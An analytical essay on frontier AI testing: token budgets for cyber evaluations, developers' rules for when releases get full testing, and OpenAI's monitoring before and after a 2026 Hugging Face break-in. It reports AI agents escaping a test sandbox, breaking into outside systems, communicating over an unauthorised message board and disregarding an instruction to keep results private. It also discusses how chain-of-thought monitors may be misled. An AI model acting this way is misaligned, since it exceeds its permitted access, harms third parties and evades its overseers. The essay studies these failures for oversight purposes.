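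The institute's rule of thumb is that a task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens and a week's work requires billions. The second figure looks high because, in the institute's fitted relationship, tokens rise no faster than human time, so a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. Still, some attempts are very long. In MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

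### Why newer models gain more

The institute summarises its cyber results as an *80% time horizon*, the length of task at which a model has an 80% chance of success. To find it, the institute estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 14-hour horizon should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours, though the model itself may finish much faster or slower.

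Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of a frontier model from about 2 hours to 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Both estimates grew six- or sevenfold, but the gap between the models widened from about 80 minutes to 10 hours. A test with the smaller budget would have missed most of that difference.

Newer models can do more with a large token budget because they use long attempts better. An agent that keeps track of its work can return to an earlier idea when the current one fails, and one that checks its results can correct a mistake before building on it. Newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which leaves more for the rest of the attempt. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

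The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten the institute's earlier estimate of the doubling time, made with the smaller budget, from 4.7 months to about three. Testing with a fixed budget therefore most underestimates the newest models, which are the ones the institute has chosen to test.

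### Two ways to spend a billion tokens

An evaluator with a billion tokens can do 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens each or 20 runs of 50 million. The table shows what the evaluator would find under each plan if every run attempted the same task and used its whole budget. The first row is close to the institute's example of how much a larger budget might matter.

| What the model can do | 400 short runs | 20 long runs |
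|---|---|---|
| Solves the task in 5% of short runs and 30% of long ones | 20 successes on average | 6 successes on average |
| Solves it in 1% of runs of either length | 98% chance of at least one success | 18% chance |
| Needs at least 30 million tokens, and then solves it in 10% of long runs | No chance | 88% chance |

Short runs are much better for finding rare successes on tasks that fit within the budget, and they give more precise estimates. Twenty successes in 400 runs put the true rate between about 3% and 8%, while six in 20 put it between 12% and 54%. If no run succeeds, 400 attempts rule out a success rate above about 0.75% at that budget, while 20 attempts rule out only rates above about 14%.

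The short runs provide no direct evidence about tasks that need more tokens than the runs allow. An evaluator could run The Last Ones 400 times at 2.5 million tokens, see 400 failures and learn nothing about whether the model could finish it with more tokens. The large number of runs might even make the evaluator more confident that it couldn't.

Many short attempts can be better than one long attempt for solving a task, as well as for measuring performance on it. In the first row, 20 short runs cost as much as one long run and have a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long run. This assumes that the model has a 5% chance of success on every attempt. If the model instead always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but repeating the attempts adds nothing. Evaluators therefore need to look at results task by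 task before choosing between more runs and longer ones.

Short runs can also cover more models. Four hundred short runs would give ten models 40 tasks each, while 20 long runs would give them two attempts each. A mixed plan of 200 short runs and ten long ones would still have a 65% chance of detecting the ability in the last row. Testers can also use a long run to tell whether the agent would have finished within a smaller budget, by recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded.

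Money is not the main obstacle to tests of this size. In the March study, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the higher price per token of a test the institute reported in December, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. The total grows when evaluators repeat long tasks many times and on many models. Running 20 tasks ten times each, at a billion tokens a run, would cost about $460,000 per model at that price. Doing this for 44 models would cost about $20 million, nearly a quarter of the institute's annual funding.

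Time may run out sooner, because evaluators can't split a single long attempt among several machines. At the speed of a typical run in the December test, an attempt of a billion tokens would take nearly nine days, so an outside team that gets a model a week before launch could not finish one in time.

### Finding a large enough budget

The institute uses the term *minimum informative budget* for a token budget large enough that a failure is evidence about the model's ability. To find it, testers raise the budget and check whether the hardest tasks the model can solve are still getting harder. If they are, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Once extra tokens no longer let the model solve harder tasks, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task. The institute was still working out how to define these budgets when it described the idea.

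Testers using this method have to spend more than the minimum budget to learn that they have reached it. A curve may also flatten and then rise again if the next successes come from much longer tasks. A budget large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. If horizons double every 4.7 months and token needs follow the institute's fitted relationship, the budget needed to test models at their limit would grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. More efficient models and falling prices would offset some of that growth.

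Irregular proposes another guide, the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. The lowest point indicates what a successful attack might cost an attacker. But choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success can hide the model's ability to do harder tasks. In the first row of the table, short runs use 50 million tokens per success and long runs about 167 million, although the model succeeds far more often in a long run.

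The institute would save the most if it could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Each doubling of the token budget has added about the same amount to the success rate, so testers could try extending the trend. If a model solved 20% of tasks at 2.5 million tokens, 25% at 5 million and 30% at 10 million, the trend would predict about 42% at 50 million. But the trend has to level off eventually, and its slope differs between models. If no short run completes a task, testers have no trend to extend. They can get some information by giving credit for intermediate steps, as the institute recommended in its first year, though a model that finishes half the steps may still be unable to do the rest.

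In 2026, the institute was developing such methods and listed whether they can work as an open question. A reliable method would let it test many models with short runs and keep the long runs for those whose predicted results were alarming. The institute would still have to test some of the others at full budget to check the predictions.

Large token budgets help on only some tasks. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. It also cites results from METR suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software tasks. The link between human time and tokens has been shown only for cyber and software work, so applying it to biology or persuasion would be a guess. Where performance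 levels off early, spare tokens are better used to test more tasks or models.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

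The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under the March study's limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of these successful runs would have failed, so the model's measured success rate would have been 50% or less instead of 100%. At least one run would probably still have succeeded, since the fastest cost only about $50, which suggests it used some 22 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model would almost certainly have appeared incapable.

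The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Bigger budgets or human help could improve them, but in some respects the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no human defenders. Although the test had five months of preparation, Help Net Security describes a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

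The institute plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. The network can show whether they have caught up with Astra, but no model can score above 12 out of 12, so measuring a stronger one will take a harder test. Other work will compete for the same staff. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is opening the institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also told him in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Testing whether better techniques work will take researchers who could otherwise be building a harder successor to Zero Energy.

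## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide which releases get full testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

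A shorter testing period doesn't have to mean less testing, because automated tests can run on many machines at once. A company can do in a weekend what might take a team weeks by hand. But red-teaming is harder to speed up, and a team that had GPT-4 for a week would have missed anything that took two months to find. One tester's recollection isn't enough to show how often that happens, but it suggests that some models need a long test, and the developers' rules determine which models get one.

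### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI published its current rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the same month. The framework concerns abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a High level, at which a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical level, at which it creates new ones. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, where it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

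OpenAI's framework applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that the company's existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. Smaller updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

Every model that meets these conditions gets *scalable evaluations*, which are automated tests, before release. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The tests measure the danger indirectly. In biology, for example, they check whether a model can provide sensitive information about each stage of making a weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best tools available.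 Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

*Deep dives* are slower and more expensive. They can include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the automated results and can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it hasn't and recommend no further action. OpenAI's senior leadership makes the final decision.

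*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI uses this arrangement because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests have to keep up. Deep dives check that the automated tests are measuring the right things.

The value of deep dives as a check on the automated tests depends on which models get them. The advisory group has most reason to ask for one when the automated results are worrying or hard to interpret. Deep dives on those models can reveal false alarms, but they can't reveal dangerous models that scored low. OpenAI promises periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but it sets no interval for them and no rule for including models with low scores.

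OpenAI partly compensates by using some tests that are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, describes tests that can rule out a dangerous level of capability but can't establish that a model has reached it. Such a test presumably consists of tasks that any dangerous model should manage, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous in that respect. But the test may wrongly clear an agent that fails for another reason, such as running out of tokens halfway through a task.

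When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, it sometimes treats the model as though it had. This can save testers a long investigation, but the company may then add safeguards the model doesn't need. With Astra, OpenAI took this precaution and also did the extra testing. It said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the formal designation in September after more evaluations.

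A less capable model may get no outside testing. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Evaluator availability matters more as developers release more models, because they all draw on the same few teams.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic does its fullest assessment mainly on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models as of a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to describe the evidence about each model and its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It publishes a system card with each new release, but not a Risk Report.

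Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Those risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The second is when it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy gives no figure for "significantly" in either case.

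A lesser release has to wait for the next Risk Report. If it comes out just after one report's coverage ends, the wait could be about seven months. Anthropic may then assess it together with similar models if the company justifies the grouping. Amar Ujala counted twelve Anthropic models released in the first ten and a half months of 2026. At that rate, a report that comes six months after the last could have six or seven new models to cover.

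Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on the strongest models. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings runs to nearly 60 pages before the appendix, and about one page separately discusses models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. This focus is a sensible way to save effort if the argument is that even the strongest model lacks the ability to do serious harm, because weaker models would lack it too. An argument that the strongest model behaves well doesn't justify the same shortcut, because a weaker model may behave worse.

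Model 2 also illustrates the judgement involved. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Staff were already using it heavily for software and engineering work, and Anthropic included it in the August report. If the model had appeared just after a report, the company would have had to decide whether the improvement significantly increased risk, and outsiders would have had very little to check that decision against.

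### The fixed triggers they replaced

Anthropic's earlier policies set numerical thresholds for full testing. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. *Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. The original 2023 policy set the time threshold at three months.

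Anthropic had trouble keeping to its three-month evaluation schedule. According to its public log of changes to the policy (2026), it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the delay let its teams get better performance out of the model. Even so, some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic concluded that the three-month cycle had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive ones and better methods. It gave no figures for the difference in quality, though researchers have such figures for drug and patent reviewers.

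Doubling the interval between tests gave up some coverage for depth, this time over the life of a model instead of across different models. A model can now change more before anyone tests it again. If abilities doubled every 4.7 months, the British institute's earlier estimate for cyber time horizons, they would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. To catch a model before it became dangerous, a test repeated every three months would have to trigger an alarm at about 64% of the dangerous level, and one repeated every six months at about 41%. The lower threshold would stop more models that were never going to become dangerous.

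Anthropic had previously required a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next dangerous level. In the 2024 revision, it asked its teams for informal estimates instead, because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. That is probably true, but Anthropic now tested less often and had no fixed margin to cover the longer gap between tests.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made a similar change. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It also planned early-warning tests with enough margin to cover the gap between rounds. The September 2025 version had no fixed intervals. Google was to assess a new frontier model when it first released it outside the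 company, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google decides what counts as "materially", as Anthropic does with "significantly".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that developers' policies share, with tests during training and before and after deployment. But a promise to test before deployment doesn't determine how thorough the tests will be, or whether a minor update counts as a new deployment.

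Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It kept a six-month maximum interval, which now applies to a report covering all its public models.

### New tools, and many small updates

Suppose a developer slightly improves a model and also gives it a web browser, a place to run code and permission to act without asking first. The product can now do much more. Under Anthropic's old trigger, the developer might not have had to do a full assessment until six months of improvements had accumulated, because adding tools doesn't increase the compute used in training.

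OpenAI's rules cover this case most directly. They apply to significant new features that make an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". The 2026 framework also requires an updated report if integrating a model into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk, at least for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's rule for releases between reports refers to a more capable model, so Anthropic would have to decide whether a model with better tools counts as more capable. Google would similarly have to decide whether better tools count as "new capabilities".

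The old capability result may still hold if the model had strong tools in the earlier test. OpenAI gives models the best tools it can find during its evaluations, so a product with weaker tools shouldn't exceed what the testers saw. The developer would still need to retest its safeguards, even if the model were identical, because a filter that reliably catches dangerous answers in a conversation may miss a dangerous series of actions in a browser.

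A series of small updates is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer regards a gain of 20 points on some test as significant and releases six monthly updates that each add five. If it compares each update with the last model it assessed fully, the fourth will trigger a new assessment. If it compares each update with the one before, none will, even though the sixth scores 30 points higher than the original model.

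Anthropic's current rule may not add up the changes across successive updates, as its fixed trigger did. The rule compares a new model with all models whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card counts. If each update's card includes even a short discussion of those risks, the next update only has to be compared with the one before it. The six-month limit on Risk Reports stops this from continuing indefinitely, but all six updates in the example fit within six months.

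One solution is to compare every new model with the same older model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded it, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. Under this rule, a series of small updates can't add up to a large improvement without triggering a report. But once ordinary new models are all well above Opus 4.5, every release needs a report, and the rule no longer helps Anthropic choose among them. The company would then have to pick a new reference model or find the capacity to report on every release.

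OpenAI decides mainly by how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, rather than how much it has changed from its predecessor. In principle, this triggers full testing whether a model approaches that level through many small updates or one large one. But OpenAI has to estimate how close the model is before running the tests that would measure it. An update that seems minor gets the full set of tests only if its gains are unexpectedly large, and OpenAI may not discover such gains without testing for them.

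The 2026 framework partly closes this gap with lighter evaluations that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers whether a model's capabilities have changed materially since the last update, so several small changes can together justify a new one. But it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases models so often that this exception could apply much of the time, and the older model may stay in service long after its successor arrives. The successor's own evaluations won't show what has changed in the older model.

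### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In June and July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the request of the US government, which wanted time for testing. The government, rather than OpenAI, had decided that the release needed more scrutiny, and it obtained extra time that outside testers can rarely get on their own.

Extra time helps most when launches would otherwise coincide. Suppose one team has ten days to test two models that are due out together and, as in the earlier examples, each day's work on a model has a 10% chance of finding its one serious flaw. If the team spends five days on each model, it has a 41% chance of finding each flaw. If one developer delays its launch by ten days, the team can spend ten days on each model, and the chance rises to 65%.

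The delay helps because it lets the team use ten days when it would otherwise have had nothing to test. If a third model is due in those days, the delay only moves the shortage from one release to another. Major developers release one or two models a week, so a team that tries to cover them all will seldom have ten free days. Even when the team has no free time, a staged release means fewer people can misuse a flaw while the testers are still looking for it.

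OpenAI has since added stages to its own process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it advances to each stage, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Reviewing models at each stage spreads the work over their development, so less of it falls in the last few days before launch.

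### Leaving the judgement to developers

A number chosen in advance can quickly become a poor guide to which releases need full testing. Effective compute was a reasonable measure when models improved mostly through larger training runs, but developers can now add abilities through tools or new reasoning methods without a larger run. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023 and that the company's models are approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there. A fixed rule also requires the same testing for risky and unimportant updates, whereas developers who can use what they know about their changes can reserve long tests for the risky ones.

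A company may also be unable to keep a strict rule. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI thinks that Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

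The main objection is that the people who make the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, its leaders do. It is often unclear whether a gain is "significant", and even an honest team with a launch date has a reason to resolve the doubt in favour of the launch.

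The companies can also fail to notice a change. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration in model development immediately and might not in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article. This particularly affects the rule on internal models, because the 30 days to publish begin when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff start using it. If Anthropic takes three months to recognise the change, it can publish four months after the model went into use and still comply with the policy.

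Vague triggers are also hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic could report that it had finished its evaluations three days late only because the old policy set a date. It would be much harder to show that the company had wrongly classified a model as not significantly more capable. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible but makes the related complaint that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

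Outside experts sometimes examine the judgement itself. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Because Risk Reports cover models already in use, such a review can come months after a release.

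Full testing is also less useful if a bad result doesn't delay anything. Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that the company's 2026 policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made anyway, including a delay to Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that the company sometimes acts on what it finds, but the policy doesn't require it to.

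A developer can set a date or a size of change that always requires a full assessment, and let its staff order others whenever they see a reason. Anthropic's six-month limit works like this, since the company can publish a Risk Report early but not late. OpenAI's six-month check is weaker because the company can decide that an exemption applies. Neither company has a fixed minimum for deep tests of models that look harmless. Deep tests of a few such models each year, chosen at random, would use little capacity and would show how often the automated tests are wrong.

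## OpenAI's monitoring before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has to monitor its models both after release and while staff use, train and test them. Before July 2026, it monitored some of this internal work much more closely than the rest. It mainly used automated monitors that checked for signs of misbehaviour in an agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons about what to do next.

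According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated its monitoring on frontier models that its own staff used and on frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning. It considered these the riskiest computing jobs because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not run the monitors on every job in which a model used tools.

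Coverage was incomplete even within those groups. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that monitoring covered "many" frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of the internal use of coding agents. A technical report OpenAI published the same day describes the focus more narrowly, as internal coding rather than research.

AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* explains why OpenAI monitored coding agents first. They had access to the code behind their own safeguards and could, in theory, influence how the company trained later models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. To keep covering most of that work, OpenAI would have had to expand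 its monitoring rapidly.

Internal use turned out to be risky. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it. According to Transformer, the model had posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private.

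### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The most serious incident began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and looked for answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its systems and obtained some internal data. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 agents were running and about 700 took part. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

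OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The long attempts that make a cyber test more informative therefore also give monitors more to watch.

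The chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI's ordinary security tools, which monitor networks and accounts, were running and raised several alerts. The table is based on OpenAI's description of what happened.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
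| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
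| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

Eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI got the alert that led it to its own agents. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

### Coverage, ranking or response

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and responders had already traced it to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were leaving one another messages. In early July, OpenAI knew that somebody had taken control of one of its services, yet it restarted the evaluations two days later.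 It could have kept them off without extra monitoring. OpenAI accepted in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report.

It is unclear why staff let the June run continue. They may have been overloaded, lacked the authority to stop it or thought they were seeing harmless cheating. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the technical report contains almost none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so uncertainty about authority was probably part of the problem.

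After the restart, agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI's timeline shows no alert until 19 July. Responders had little to act on, so poor response doesn't explain what happened in that period. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitors it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have left enough time to stop the run. But the company had improved those monitors by studying this incident, so they should do well on it. The version available in early July might have done worse.

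Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). It presumably missed at least some of that activity when it happened, which suggests that the gaps in its monitoring went beyond one evaluation.

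OpenAI's ranking of risks helps explain why these evaluations ran without the monitors. By its own criteria they should have ranked high, since they involved frontier models that had tools and were instructed to exploit software. Turning off safeguards added to the risk. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The company presumably ranked the evaluations lower because it trusted the sandbox, which it had tested, to keep agents away from sensitive systems. That assumption was reasonable at the start of May, but by the end of the month one of OpenAI's teams had seen evidence against it.

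OpenAI later found that the problem had also started before the evaluation, during a training run that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe forbidden systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both increased during that run, and training had sometimes rewarded the probing. It is unclear whether monitors covered the run. If they did, more coverage alone would not have been enough.

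Concentrating monitoring on the riskiest workloads was not in itself a mistake, but the rule of equal marginal returns rarely justifies leaving a group completely unmonitored. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its coding agents, so moving a little of that effort to cyber evaluations would probably have found more problems.

Even a small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a monitor had read the reasoning of 12 of the 1,200 agents, chosen at random, it would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing all 700 participants. Early detection requires a larger sample. If only 20 agents had been involved, a sample of 12 would have had an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 120 an 88% chance. The monitor would still have had to recognise the behaviour as a problem, and somebody would have had to act on the alert.

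The evidence for slow response is the strongest, because OpenAI already had enough information to keep the evaluations switched off. But a better response in June would have depended on ordinary security tools being able to detect what the agents did. Once the agents stopped triggering alerts, OpenAI needed the monitors it had assigned elsewhere.

### Wider coverage and faster stops

OpenAI now aims to run chain-of-thought monitors on every workload that connects a model to tools. By 18 August, it required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. OpenAI still monitors selectively, but it now chooses mainly by model capability, which doesn't depend on whether a sandbox works. The disadvantage is that less capable models can fall outside the requirement.

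In the new system, a detector that uses little compute screens the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. They examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions.

A model's chain of thought may mislead the investigators who read it. As Forlini notes, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Looking at actions as well provides some protection, since an agent can give a harmless reason for a harmful action.

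OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. Under a new rule, it expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it.

In August, people still had to carry out those pauses. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that lets a monitor stop a research job without waiting for a person. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. This makes stopping faster, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before a person or a monitor orders the stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request to the models it covers. Researchers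 also need an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that a job is safe, before they can run agents.

OpenAI also had to move its research into environments with stronger isolation, which took engineers considerable time. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to be moved in mid-August. The company moved safety and alignment work first, presumably so it could continue the research it needed to judge when other work was safe to restart.

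### How false alarms fill a working day

OpenAI says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. At that rate, the company would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to fit monitoring into the same total computing budget. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the additional computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

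OpenAI's August posts do not say how many people review alerts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. It is therefore unknown how much staff time the reviews take, but an illustrative calculation shows why staff time could become the limit on monitoring.

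Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,200 agents once an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false. The number of agents matches the July evaluation, and the other figures are invented. The monitor would make 28,800 checks a day.

| False alarms per check | False alerts a day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 1.8 |
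| 1 in 100 | 288 | 144 | 18 |

If a monitor correctly passes 99% of harmless activity, reviewing its false alarms from one evaluation would take 18 people a day. At a company with 100,000 agents, even one false alarm in 1,000 checks would produce 2,400 alerts a day, which would take 150 shifts to review.

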